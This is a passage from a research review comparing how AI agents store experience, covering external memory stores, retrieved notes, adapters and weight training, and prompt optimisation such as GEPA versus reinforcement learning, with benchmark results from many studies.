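On 65 unseen GAIA questions, the scores were 66.0 and 52.3 percent, a difference of about nine questions. However, the agent never used most of the skills it had improved during training, because no test question was similar enough. During training, its GAIA score had risen from 65.1 to 91.6 percent, but only because it could retry questions after the judge marked its answers wrong.

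*Memento-Skills* also has a trained router, which ranked a suitable skill first in 58 percent of cases, compared with 53 percent for an untrained embedding model. The agent's success rate was nearly the same with either (80 versus 79 percent). In both Memento systems, then, the contents of the memory matter more than the trained method of searching it.

*Metis* (2026), a comparison of text and code memories, describes code as efficient but brittle when tasks vary.

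### Four attempts at the same banking tasks

In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave agents the same tasks repeatedly and measured how much they improved. They used 97 banking tasks from $\tau$-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The agent talks with a simulated customer, played by GPT-5.2, and changes records in a bank's database. It succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state. It isn't given the bank's rules and has to look for them in about 700 policy documents. Leading models succeed only about 25 percent of the time, and the best reach about 40 percent even with the right documents in the prompt.

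The harness ran every task once before it repeated any, until each had four trials. Tablan and colleagues compared three agents:

- The control could search all the policy documents but kept nothing between trials.
- The verdict agent learned after each trial whether it had succeeded, which is one bit of information. After a success it saved a rule about what had worked, and after a failure it could save only a warning.
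- The correction agent also received the verified sequence of actions after each failure, along with a comparison between those actions and its own.

The two learning agents stored rules of the form "when this situation arises, do this". A rule might record which card to apply for when a customer wants high cash back and refuses an annual fee. The agents wrote rules only after a conversation ended, and had to search for them during the next one. The table gives the results, including the hold rate, which is the probability that an agent that solves a task in one trial also solves it in the next.

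| Model and agent | Success per trial | Tasks solved at least once | Hold rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, control | 6.4% | 13 | |
| Mistral Large, verdicts | 10.3% | 16 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large, corrections | 17.0% | 32 | 0.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, control | 24.8% | 40 | |
| Claude Sonnet 5, corrections | 39.7% | 62 | 0.83 |

With Mistral Large, the control succeeded in 25 of 388 conversations, the verdict agent in 40 (1.6 times the control's rate) and the correction agent in 66 (2.6 times). Corrections also let the agent solve 22 of the 84 tasks that the control never solved, compared with five for verdicts. Sonnet with corrections solved 28 of the 57 tasks that its own control never solved.

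These gains came between trials. On Mistral Large, the correction agent solved nine tasks in the first trial, close to the control's six, and 23 in the fourth. On Sonnet, it went from 26 to 48. The control had the same documents throughout and didn't improve.

The hold rates need a baseline, because an agent without memory also tends to succeed repeatedly on easy tasks. The equivalent figures for the controls were 0.61 with Mistral Large and 0.70 with Sonnet. The correction agent's rate was 0.65 with Mistral Large, which is hardly better than no memory, and 0.83 with Sonnet, which is a clear improvement. The verdict agent's rate of 0.88 is the highest, but it comes from a small group of tasks that the agent had solved without being shown how.

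The benchmark's usual measure of reliability, pass^k, would have hidden much of this learning. It is the chance that $k$ trials drawn from the four all succeeded. For a task with $c$ successes it equals

$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{4}{k}$$

An agent that fails once, learns the rule and then succeeds three times has a pass^1 of 0.75 and a pass^4 of 0. All three Mistral agents have a pass^4 of 0.031.

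### Recall and general learning

The correction contains the answer. Tablan and colleagues instruct the agent to copy the verified actions word for word into its rule, and their software rejects any rule that omits a critical value. The agent can then look up what to do when the same task returns. The 2.6-fold gain therefore includes recall of answers as well as any more general learning.

In discussing this objection, Tablan and colleagues point out that the simulated customer behaves differently each time, so the agent has to recognise the situation before it can apply a rule. This is a fair point, since the agent on Mistral Large still failed 74 of the 97 tasks after three rounds of corrections. Storing the answer was far from enough. They also argue that the rules must contain general knowledge because they help a different model, but another model can read a stored answer just as easily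 as a general rule.

The first trials are a better test of whether lessons help with new tasks. By the time the harness reached the last tasks in the first round, the store already held lessons from most of the others. General lessons about banking should have helped with those later tasks, yet first-trial success was about the same as the control's for both models. Tablan and colleagues suggest that each task in this benchmark depends on its own decisive rule, which may well be true. The agents improved on tasks they had seen before, but there is no sign that they improved on new ones. Improvement on repeated tasks is still useful in a bank, where many customers have the same problem.

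The verdict agent gives cleaner evidence because it had to find every solution itself, but its gain was small, with a 95 percent interval of 0.8 to 7.2 percentage points. Part of that gain may be recall, since the agent saved the actions that had worked. The researchers also didn't test this agent on Sonnet.

Researchers could separate the two effects by changing a decisive detail, such as the customer's income, when a task returns, so that the copied action becomes wrong, or by keeping some tasks back until the end. Testing an agent that stores the raw correction without writing a rule would also help show whether writing the rule adds anything.

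The feedback in this experiment was always correct, whereas a real customer may complain about a correct decision or never reply. Each condition ran only once. All three authors work at The Memory Company, which makes Spark, the memory system they tested. But they have released their harness and data.

### Moving a memory to another model

Tablan and colleagues also froze the two stores built from corrections and let each model read the other's. Mistral Large's score rose from 6.4 to 28.9 percent with Sonnet's store, and Sonnet's score rose from 24.8 to 31.4 percent with Mistral's.

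Mistral Large did better with Sonnet's memory than it did with its own, even by the fourth trial, when it solved 23.7 percent of tasks with its own memory. Sonnet had solved more tasks while building its memory, so it had more working rules to pass on. Tablan and colleagues looked separately at tasks that the model using the memory never solved alone but the model that built it had solved. On these, Mistral succeeded in about 31 percent of trials with Sonnet's memory, and Sonnet succeeded in about 32 percent with Mistral's, though the second figure comes from only seven tasks.

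The verified actions in Mistral's rules came from the benchmark, and Mistral only had to describe when to use them, which helps explain how a much stronger model could learn from its rules. The result supports Letta's expectation that learning stored as text moves with the workspace. Both models worked on the same 97 tasks, so the result doesn't address Xu and colleagues' doubt that the new model could handle new combinations.

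Transferring memory between models can also do harm. Tablan and colleagues cite MemCollab, a 2026 study in which one model's memory could make another score lower than it did with no memory, because the notes contained the first model's habits as well as facts about the task. Rules that specify exact actions probably contain fewer of these habits.

### How readily models use stored advice

A correct lesson helps only if the model uses it. *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory* (Hassell, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared six models on seven sets of questions, including medical facts and people's tastes in games and films. Each model answered training questions, saw the correct answers and wrote critiques of its own responses. For each new question, it received its critiques from the five most similar training questions and a summary of all the critiques.

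Memory raised the models' accuracy by an average of 8.1 points, with gains ranging from 3.2 points for Llama 4 Scout to 13.8 for GPT-5. GPT-5 gained 12.6 points from similar questions and their correct answers alone, so its critiques added little. Memory helped a lot with predicting a person's tastes, where a few examples reveal a pattern, but hardly at all with medical facts, where knowing one answer seldom helps with another.

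Some models wrote critiques that supported their original wrong answers even after being shown the correct ones, so Hassell and colleagues made them restate the correct answer before explaining it.

The researchers call a model's openness to reasoning supplied in its context "suggestibility". Their employer, Megagon Labs, reports in its summary, *Memory-Augmented Learning for LLM Agents Without Fine-Tuning*, that suggestibility had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the gain from memory. This correlation is moderate, so other factors also matter. The company warns that a suggestible model may be easier to mislead with malicious text.

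The form of the advice also affects whether a model uses it. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tampered with the memories of four agent systems. Performance usually fell sharply when they emptied records of past attempts or replaced them with irrelevant ones, but often hardly changed when they damaged condensed notes. Larger models in the Qwen3 series performed better overall but were no more sensitive to what the notes contained.

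ReasoningBank, one of the four systems, stores only condensed notes. Removing the notes lowered its success rate on WebArena, but replacing their text with irrelevant statements or strings of symbols made little difference. Part of ReasoningBank's gain may therefore come from having notes in the prompt, regardless of their content. That would also explain why inaccurate judges did little harm.

Models also differ in how they fail when they do follow notes. Zhao and colleagues examined tasks that an agent solved without notes and failed with them. With Qwen3-32B, the notes usually distracted the agent from its goal. Gemini 2.5 Flash was more likely to rely on an outdated assumption about a page or to stop before checking its work.

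Zhao and colleagues recommend notes that are concrete and closely tied to the task. The banking rules fit that description because they specified exact actions and values. The prompt also reminded the agent to follow a verified rule or explain why it didn't apply. The notes that models use most readily are also the closest to stored answers, which is a problem for anyone who wants agents to learn general lessons.

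A harness could check whether a memory has the intended effect before keeping it. In *From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (2026), the agent picks out the important decisions in a finished episode, writes a memory about each one and replays the decision with that memory in its context. A memory could make the original action more or less likely, whether or not the action had succeeded, so a memory about a mistake can lead the agent to repeat it.

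## The same experience placed in weights or in context

When researchers compare trained agents with agents that have external memories, the agents usually differ in more than where they store experience. Memento outscored the trained agent DeepResearcher, for example, but the two ran on different models. Even when two agents share the same history, one may train on complete transcripts while the other reads selected lessons. To find out whether the place of storage matters, researchers need to put the same experience in one model's weights and, separately, in its context, then test both versions on the same new tasks.

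Wu, Ding and Huang (2026), in *Not All Experience Belongs in the Weights*, write this comparison as a difference between two success rates:

$$\Delta(c) = U(W_c) - U(C_c)$$

Here $c$ is a set of items from the agent's past and $U$ is the success rate on new tasks. $W_c$ is the model after training on those items, and $C_c$ is the original model with the same items available in its context. A positive $\Delta$ means the trained model succeeds more often. The two versions can't receive exactly the same material, because training needs examples of correct behaviour while a prompt can contain advice. For instance, to teach a button's location, Wu and colleagues train one version on a screenshot paired with the right tap and give the other a written note in its prompt.

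### A robot arm with and without its memory

In *Externalise the Memory*, Tu (2026) made this comparison with a simulated robot and registered the hypotheses and main tests before any training. The robot's left arm has to come within 5 cm of a cube. In each round, the vision-language model Gemma-4-31B chooses a target position based on the current scene, and a controller moves the arm there. The episode fails after 40 rounds, or after five rounds without progress.

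The teacher in this experiment is Gemma with an external memory. After each episode it writes a short recap. At the start of the next one, the harness finds the past episodes that looked most similar and adds their lessons, outcomes and opening camera images to the prompt. Tu froze this memory at 547 recaps and used recordings of the teacher to train four adapters for the same model. All four learned from the same 2,791 rounds, 992 good examples and 1,799 bad ones. They differed only in what they learned to write before each action: nothing, the teacher's reasoning, the gist of the retrieved lessons, or both.

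Tu then ran 100 episodes with each adapter, using the same starting positions. The table shows how many succeeded with and without access to the frozen store.

| What the adapter learned to write | Without the store | With the store |
|---|---|---|
| Action only | 25 | 53 |
| Reasoning and action | 15 | 49 |
| Lessons and action | 19 | 55 |
| Lessons, reasoning and action | 26 | 53 |
| No adapter | 22 (separate run) | 48 |

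The main test was whether training could move the memory into the weights. Without the store, the adapter trained on lessons and reasoning succeeded 26 times and the action-only adapter 25 times, a difference of one point (95 percent interval −11 to +13). Tu calls the test underpowered because a difference had to reach about 14 points to be significant, and the design had roughly a one-in-four chance of detecting a true gain of 10 points. Tu therefore withdrew the claim that the memory had entered the weights, but did not claim to have refuted it.

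The action-only adapter is also an unusual control because it learned from the same teacher, whose movements already reflected the retrieved lessons. The one-point difference therefore measures only what the wording of the lessons adds to those movements, not the full value of training on memory-assisted behaviour. The model with no adapter and no memory is a better baseline for measuring that full value. It succeeded 22 times in 100, about as often as the adapters, although it started from different positions.

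Access to the store had a much larger effect. It raised the reasoning adapter's successes from 15 to 49, a gain of 34 points (interval 21 to 45), with no change to the adapter's weights. Tu labels this result exploratory because the plan had not listed it as a main test. In the preregistered test, the same adapter with the store scored 23 points higher (interval 10 to 35) than the lessons-and-reasoning adapter without it. Tu had expected this gap to be small, assuming that training could replace retrieval.

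In October 2026, Tu registered further predictions and gave the store to the other three adapters, which gained between 27 and 36 points. Tu had predicted that the model with no adapter would do worse than the reasoning adapter with the store, but they scored almost the same, 48 and 49. At this sample size, an adapter could still be adding up to 15 points, but there is no sign that it does.

A fault in the simulator restarted some long episodes from a new position. Counting only successes before the restart changes the two main gains to 36 and 29 points, so the fault doesn't affect the conclusion. A more important limitation is that the adapters learned from the text of the lessons, while the prompt contained both text and images. Tu did not test the text and images separately, so the images may account for much of the gains.

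### Average and situation-specific corrections

Tu's explanation is that training transfers the correction that helps on average, while retrieval supplies the correction that a particular situation needs. Suppose the model aims too far to the right, by 2 cm in half of its episodes and by 10 cm in the other half. If $c(s)$ is the correction needed in situation $s$, the constant $b$ with the smallest mean squared error is the average:

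$$b^* = \mathbb{E}[c(s)], \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[(c(s) - b^*)^2\right] = \text{Var}(c(s))$$

The best constant is 6 cm, which leaves the arm 4 cm off every time. An agent that retrieves a lesson from a similar episode can apply 2 cm or 10 cm as required.

The robot's first moves fit this account. Tu measured how far sideways the model aimed in the first round, in grid units of 0.45 cm. The average was −23.5 for the teacher without memory and −15.8 for the teacher with a well-developed memory. All four adapters averaged between −15.8 and −18.2, including the one that had learned only actions, so training transferred the average shift. With the store attached, the reasoning adapter averaged −7.1, and its aim varied more between episodes (standard deviation 14.4, compared with 8 to 10 for the adapters alone).

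More variation could mean more noise, so Tu also checked whether the first move correlated with the correction each episode needed. In the October controls, the correlations were between 0.29 and 0.49. The adapters without the store showed no positive correlation. Tu calculated those last figures after seeing the main results, so they are weaker evidence than a registered test.

The rule is too strong as a general claim about neural networks. A network's output depends on its input, so its weights can hold different responses to different situations, and Gemma already uses its weights this way when it recognises a cube. Tu limits the claim to this training method and names two other possible causes, too few examples and an adapter too small to represent the full pattern. By the third round, the adapters' moves did correlate with those of the agent that used the store, in one case at 0.40.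 This could reflect some situation-specific learning, or only that both agents were looking at the same cube. The safer reading is that the 992 good examples were enough to teach an average, but that teaching a whole map from situations to corrections probably takes many more.

A second experiment used a harder reaching task and a smaller store of 100 recaps, of which about 28 recorded a success for the arm that counted. Successes rose from 14 in 100 without the store to 20 in 100 with it, but the 6-point gain was not significant (interval −4.5 to +16.4). Nine episodes succeeded only with retrieval, and three succeeded only without it. Those nine started an average of 13.9 cm from the goal, compared with 21.6 cm for episodes that failed both with and without retrieval.

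The harness in Tu's study retrieves lessons only once, at the start of an episode, so a good lesson can point the arm in the right direction, but nothing corrects its course later. *Relevance Does Not Imply Applicability* (2026), a study of agents that operate phone apps for particular users, reports a similar pattern. With the best existing methods, records of a user's past behaviour raised accuracy on the first decision from 28.3 to 62.3 percent but helped less with later actions. The study recommends selecting from the records again at every new screen.

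The results on the harder task also fit the rule poorly. The teacher's average first move was −17.1 units and the adapter's was only −4.8, so training had not transferred even the average. Attaching the store restored it to −17.2. The registered test for greater variation between episodes found no difference. Tu points out that this adapter had about half as many good examples (511 rounds rather than 992), which suggests that training also needs a minimum amount of data to transfer an average.

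### Different kinds of experience in phone agents

Wu and colleagues found that whether experience works better in the weights or in context depends on the kind of experience. They tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on MobileGym, a simulated phone, and AndroidWorld, which uses real apps. A program divided each agent's past attempts into four kinds of item. The researchers put each kind into the context or an adapter and tested the agent on new tasks.

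Before any training, they also measured two properties of each item. Recurrence, $r$, is how often the item comes up in unrelated tasks in the same app. State-conditionality, $\kappa$, is how much the item's usefulness depends on the app being in the same state as when the agent learned it. The last column gives $\Delta$ on MobileGym in percentage points.

| Kind of item | What it records | $r$ | $\kappa$ | Weights minus context |
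|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locator | Where a named button or field is | 0.39 | 0.10 | +4.9 |
| Lesson | An action that failed and the one that later worked | 0.45 | 0.53 | +1.5 |
| State fact | A condition that must hold before an action works | 0.32 | 0.56 | −4.1 |
| Procedure | A short sequence of steps | 0.05 | 0.66 | −4.2 |

Locators raised the success rate by 6.7 points when placed in the weights and by 1.8 points when placed in context. Procedures raised it by 1.0 point in the weights and 5.2 points in context. The result for lessons was less clear because the interval included zero in half of the combinations of model and environment.

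Wu and colleagues combine the two properties in a linear score and send an item to the weights if the score is positive:

$$s = 11.29\,r - 5.73\,\kappa - 1.28$$

A locator scores about $4.40 - 0.57 - 1.28 = 2.55$ and goes into the weights. A procedure scores about $0.56 - 3.78 - 1.28 = -4.50$ and stays in context. When the researchers fitted the rule to two models and applied it to the third, it predicted the better place in all 24 cases. This is weaker evidence than the count suggests, because each kind of item had similar properties on every model, so a rule that sorted the four kinds correctly for two models would probably do so for another.

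In a tougher check, the researchers divided the lessons and state facts by how often each item recurred. The rule predicted that the frequent half would do better in the weights and the rare half in context, and this was true of all 12 groups. They also copied every procedure eight times in the training data to imitate frequent recurrence, which shrank the disadvantage of the weights from 4.2 points to 0.8. This suggests that procedures did badly in the weights partly because the model had seen each one so rarely, which fits the reading that Tu's results reflect how much data each route needs.

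The two studies disagree about lessons, which helped Tu's robot only in context but which Wu's rule favours putting in the weights. Tu suggests that Wu's lessons may be general rules, and so average knowledge. But in Wu's measurements, a lesson's usefulness depended on the situation almost as much as a state fact's did. Wu's rule favours the weights for lessons because they had the highest recurrence of the four kinds. Tu's distinction between average and situation-specific knowledge leaves out recurrence, and probably should include it.

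Sorting the items by the rule worked better than putting them all in the weights or all in context. On MobileGym, the success rate averaged over the three models was 19.2 percent without experience, 28.5 percent with everything in context, 28.0 percent with everything in the weights, and 33.2 percent with the items sorted. Reversing the rule's assignments gave 24.3 percent. On AndroidWorld, sorting beat the better of those two options for two of the models and matched it for the third.

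Models could also use each other's procedures more easily as notes in context than as training data. Qwen3-VL-8B gained 3.6 points from reading its own procedures, about as much from reading those of a model from another family, and 4.8 from reading those of a 32-billion-parameter relative. Training on its own procedures added 0.9 points, but training on the larger relative's lowered its score by 1.4, and training on the other family's lowered it by 7.5. Wu and colleagues conclude that training pulls a model away from its usual way of acting, which hurts performance when the examples come from a model that acts differently.

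Knowledge in the weights is also hard to override after an app changes. In one experiment, researchers trained agents on the old versions of some apps and tested them on the new versions. The outdated training lowered success by 8.4 points, while up-to-date notes without that training raised it by 3.3. Agents with both scored 2.7 to 12.7 points lower than agents with the notes alone. Where the two versions called for different actions, the agents often followed neither the old training nor the new note, especially for items that recurred frequently.

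### Results that favour training

Ashok, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *How To Train Your World Model*, compared fine-tuning a language model on recorded steps with keeping it frozen and showing it the five most similar steps from the same records. Fine-tuning usually worked better when the task was to predict what an action would do, which is the job of the Simulator's program in DreamTeam. In both cases, a separate frozen agent proposed five actions, the language model (the world model) predicted the result of each, and the agent picked the action with the best predicted result.

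The comparison covered four models in five text environments. The agent earned more with a fine-tuned world model than with one that used retrieval in 15 of the 20 settings. Retrieval won in all four settings of Chameleon, a game in which players try to expose the one who doesn't know a secret word, and one setting was a tie. The advantage of fine-tuning varied widely. With Llama 3 8B in an online shop, the agent earned 49 percent of what it could have earned with perfect predictions when the world model was fine-tuned, and 24 percent when it used retrieval. With Gemma-4-31B in the same shop, the figures were 94 and 92 percent.

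The amount of experience also matters. In two of the environments, retrieval came close to its best performance with 40 recorded steps, then levelled off or declined slightly. Fine-tuning was nearly useless until it had about 80 steps, but continued to improve with more. An agent that has just started a new job is therefore better off with retrieval, even where fine-tuning would eventually perform better.

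Poor search may explain part of fine-tuning's advantage. Ashok and colleagues estimated that, in the two environments they examined, the search put the most useful of 20 candidate records among its top five less than 70 percent of the time. When they searched first for similar situations and then for similar actions, the reward in TextWorld, a text adventure, rose from 6.50 to 12.62. The comparison over 20 settings used the simpler search. A world model trained to use retrieved records performed best in 17 of those settings.

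Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory*, put training inside the episode itself. Their system, TMEM, works through a long conversation or search until its context reaches a set limit. The model then writes question-and-answer pairs about what it has just read, trains a small adapter on them, and clears its working context. For each affected weight matrix $W$, the model continues with

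$$W' = W + BA$$

where $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices with few entries. $A$ stays fixed, and $B$ starts at zero and changes with each round of training. The agent thus acts with slightly different weights after each update.

TMEM weakens one argument for workspaces, that fine-tuning is too slow for an agent that must adapt within a single episode. On LongMemEval-S, which asks questions about long chat histories, an episode with Qwen3-4B took 6.6 seconds with TMEM, 5.1 with written summaries and 15.3 with retrieved notes. But TMEM needed nearly twice as much graphics memory as either alternative, and it requires access to the model's weights, which many operators don't have.

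TMEM scored highest on most of the tests. With Qwen3-8B on LongMemEval-S, its F1 score was 41.9, compared with 31.7 for summaries and 29.0 for retrieval. With Qwen3-4B, its lead over summaries was smaller (41.2 to 36.5). On LoCoMo, another test of long conversations, Qwen3-4B scored 25.7 with both TMEM and retrieval. Gains on search tasks were 1 to 2 points.

These results don't show that the weights were the better place, because the methods stored different content. TMEM trained on question-and-answer pairs, while its competitors kept summaries or linked notes. No version kept the same pairs in the frozen model's prompt, which would be the obvious control. The format clearly matters, since training Qwen3-4B on the raw conversation gave an F1 score of 10.4 on LongMemEval-S, compared with 35.4 for free-form summaries and 41.2 for question-and-answer pairs. In the conversation tests, the instructions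 for writing new pairs also have a field for the earlier pairs, so some text may have been kept between updates. The instructions include the final question too, which lets the model choose facts that will help to answer it, whereas an agent at work seldom knows in advance what it will need to remember.

*Harness the Memory* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an independent comparison, found much weaker results for a different adapter method. It gave 11 memory methods the same histories and tested them with three models, though not every method could run in every setting. In the results for Qwen3-32B below, the first two columns show scores out of 1 for answers about long conversations, and the others show success rates on simulated household tasks (ALFWorld) and difficult programming problems (BigCodeBench-Hard).

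| Method | LoCoMo | LongMemEval-S | Household tasks | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | | | 22.4% | 17.6% |
| Adapter | 0.399 | 0.290 | 29.9% | 14.2% |
| Retrieved raw text (by meaning) | 0.582 | 0.548 | 27.6% | 18.2% |
| Graph of facts and their links | 0.683 | 0.627 | 23.1% | 16.2% |
| Distilled strategies | | | 32.1% | 17.6% |
| Full history in the prompt | 0.669 | 0.190 | | |

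The adapter was poor at recalling facts but came close to the best method on household tasks, where it added only about 5 percent to the running time. With Qwen3-8B, however, it succeeded on 3.0 percent of the household tasks, compared with 5.7 percent without memory. Huang and colleagues say it recalled facts poorly because an agent can't inspect or search what an adapter has learned. It also scored low when facts changed over time (0.17 to 0.22 with Qwen3-32B), because it couldn't update individual facts.

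TMEM's good results on LongMemEval-S do not necessarily conflict with this. The two studies used different measures and trained their adapters differently, and TMEM's own experiments show how much the results depend on the form of the training examples. Huang and colleagues tested only one way of writing memories into weights, so their results can't rule out better ones. Comparisons that give training and workspace editing the same budget are a separate kind of evidence.

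### Raw transcripts and edited notes

Experience placed in context can be kept as raw records or as notes that the agent has edited. *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (2025) includes a baseline for comparing the two. The full-history version of its agent sees all earlier problems and answers unedited, while the main version sees a short set of notes that a model revises as it works. Because the transcript alone might be enough, an agent with edited notes has to outperform the full-history version to show that editing helps.

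Editing can also destroy information. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), which introduced the ACE method, describes a failure called context collapse. A model that repeatedly rewrites all its notes may suddenly compress a long, detailed text into a short summary and perform worse because of the lost detail. ACE adds and revises individual entries instead of rewriting everything. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) lists immunity to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills during new training, among the advantages of editing context. This holds for the model's weights, but an agent can still lose a lesson by deleting it from its notes.

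In Lee and colleagues' text-classification experiments, ACE did no better than plain in-context learning with all the raw training examples in the prompt. But after months of work, an agent may have too many examples to fit in a prompt.

In Huang and colleagues' experiments, using the full history worked nearly as well as the best method on LoCoMo. Its score fell to 0.190 on LongMemEval-S, probably because the longer histories overflowed the context window. The researchers couldn't test it on the household and programming tasks, where the accumulated history was too long for any of the models.

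Retrieving selected pieces of the raw history avoids the size limit. On household tasks with Qwen3-32B, the distilled strategies, which follow ReasoningBank's method, scored 32.1 percent, significantly better than the 21.6 percent for a keyword search over raw records. But they were only slightly ahead of the keyword search with Qwen3-8B and behind it with Gemma 4. On the programming problems, the keyword search beat the strategies with two of the three models, by small margins. An old solution can be reused almost word for word in a new program, whereas an old household episode contains many details that don't apply.

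Retrieving more items had opposite effects on different tasks. Answers about conversations were better with 20 retrieved items than with one. On household tasks, success with distilled strategies fell by about seven points as the number of items rose from one to five, and success with raw retrieval fell below the no-memory baseline. Huang and colleagues examined one model's attention, the weighting that determines how much each part of the input affects the output. With more items, attention shifted from the rest of the task to the retrieved text, which helps if the answer is in an old conversation but hurts if the agent needs information about its current surroundings.

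Wu and colleagues separated the effects of editing experience and selecting it. They gave phone agents either raw records of past steps or edited notes, and chose which to provide based on either the wording of the task or the current state of the app. The table shows the gain in success rate over an agent without experience, in percentage points.

| What the agent read | Selected by task wording | Selected by app state |
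|---|---|---|
| Raw step records | +1.4 | +1.6 |
| Edited procedures | +1.3 | +5.2 |
| Edited state facts | +1.6 | +5.0 |

Neither editing the experience nor selecting it by state helped much alone. Edited notes were no better than raw records when the harness selected them by task wording. Selecting raw records by state instead hardly improved results. Retrieving one complete past attempt was slightly worse than having no experience.

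The content of the notes also mattered in these experiments. Notes from unrelated apps lowered the success rate by 1.6 points, and shuffling the notes among situations removed nearly all of the benefit. By contrast, agents in Zhao and colleagues' tests of ReasoningBank did about as well when irrelevant text replaced their notes. Wu's notes named a specific next step or condition and appeared on the screen where it applied, so an agent had more reason to act on them.

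## Weight training, workspace editing and both on the same tasks

Controlled experiments give two versions of a model the same experience, but in practice weight training and workspace editing each gather their own experience. An operator choosing between them wants to know which works better on a given budget. Researchers usually measure that budget in rollouts, where a rollout is one complete attempt at a task. This measure leaves out some costs, such as the cost of running the model that writes the edits and the cost of each later use.

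### How GEPA edits a prompt

The best-known comparison is in *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025). GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, improves a system's prompts while the weights stay fixed. The system may call a model several times, for example once to write a search query and again to summarise the results.

In each round, GEPA picks a version of the system from its pool and runs it on three training tasks. It collects the model's reasoning, the tool calls, the scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error message or a list of documents that the search missed. A model reads this record and rewrites one of the prompts. GEPA runs the new version on the same three tasks. If the score improves, it tests the version on a validation set and adds it to the pool.

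To choose which version to build on, GEPA finds the versions that score highest on each validation task and discards any version that another one matches or beats on every task. It picks among the rest at random, with odds proportional to the number of tasks on which each one leads. Suppose version A solves tasks 1, 2 and 3, while version B solves only task 4. A has the better average, but GEPA still builds on B a quarter of the time because only B solves task 4. If GEPA always built on the version with the best average, it could use its whole budget refining one strategy. On four benchmarks, GEPA's selection rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points for always picking the best version.

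### GEPA against reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning method. In GRPO, the model attempts each task several times. If attempt $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If three of 12 attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all 12 fail, the rewards don't distinguish them and the model learns nothing about the task. Written feedback on the same 12 failures could still tell GEPA what to change.

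Both methods used Qwen3-8B. GRPO trained an adapter with 24,000 rollouts per benchmark, while GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051. The table shows test scores.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Original prompts | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Questions that need several documents | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench | Following precise instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
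| HoVer | Finding evidence for a claim | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | Getting outside help without leaking private data | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | Mathematics | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA scored 5.9 points higher than GRPO on average with about a sixth of the rollouts. It spent most of those on validation and needed only 79 to 737 training rollouts to reach its best prompts. Most of its lead comes from HotpotQA and HoVer, where the feedback listed the documents still missing. GRPO received only a number, so GEPA had more information to learn from, in addition to storing what it learned in prompts instead of weights. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) recommends separating these effects when reading such comparisons. A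 method's result depends on the behaviours it can produce, how efficiently it searches for them, and how much information the feedback contains.

GRPO might also have improved much more with further training. It had gained one point on HotpotQA after 24,000 rollouts, and Agrawal and colleagues mention that other researchers use up to hundreds of thousands. To check whether the adapter was limiting GRPO, they trained all the weights on a shorter version of HoVer, and GEPA kept a similar lead.

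The prompts optimised with Qwen3-8B also worked on another company's model, raising the average score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini from 53.0 to 62.0. Prompts optimised on GPT-4.1 Mini itself raised it to 65.2.

### Later tests of GEPA

With more training, the result reverses. *Learning, Fast and Slow*, whose authors include GEPA's lead author, tested Qwen3-8B on CodeIO, where the model predicts the output of a Python function. GEPA alone raised accuracy from 22.8 to 30.2 percent, while reinforcement learning reached 41.4 percent after 1,100 steps, or about 280,000 rollouts. On a hard subset of HoVer, GEPA raised accuracy from 2.6 to 10.1 percent, and reinforcement learning reached 19.7 percent. Editing text seems to improve accuracy more over the first few thousand rollouts, while training the weights keeps improving it for much longer. Ashok and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared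 retrieval with fine-tuning.

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, examined why prompt search works on some tasks and not others. With Qwen3-4B, GEPA improved results on IFBench but not on AIME, the one benchmark that GRPO had won in 2025. Suppose an optimiser tries $N$ prompts on one question, $M$ times each, and let $q$ be a prompt's true success rate. The expected variance of the measured scores is

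$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)\frac{\text{mean}[q(1-q)]}{M} + \text{Var}(q)$$

The mean and variance are taken over the $N$ prompts. The first term measures variation due to luck, and the second measures real differences between prompts. If two prompts have success rates of 40 and 60 percent and each is tried once, the luck term is 0.12 and the second term is 0.01, so the optimiser can hardly tell which prompt is better. With 32 attempts each, the luck term falls to 0.004.

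A good prompt tends to help with most questions on IFBench, but on AIME a prompt that helps with one problem may hurt on another. These effects cancel out, so the real differences between prompts on AIME were small, and adding more questions made them smaller. Gao and colleagues therefore trained on only the two AIME questions that best separated good prompts from bad ones. The resulting prompt also raised scores on other reasoning benchmarks and helped a 30-billion-parameter model. Prompt search can therefore help with mathematics, but it needs carefully chosen practice problems.

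Other studies have questioned GEPA's lead over rival prompt optimisers. *PrefPO* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 87.0 percent for GEPA and 87.5 percent for its own method over ten runs on nine reasoning tasks. MIPROv2, which GEPA had beaten by a wide margin in 2025, beat both on three of the tasks. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites work by Chang and Chen in which a simpler prompt search was competitive and GRPO did better on some tasks.

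### Training weights and prompts together

An operator with access to the weights can use both weight training and workspace editing. *Learning, Fast and Slow* combines them in Fast-Slow Training (FST). Before every six steps of reinforcement learning, GEPA revises a set of four to eight prompts for the current model. During those six steps, FST divides each problem's rollouts equally among the prompts and compares all of them as one group.

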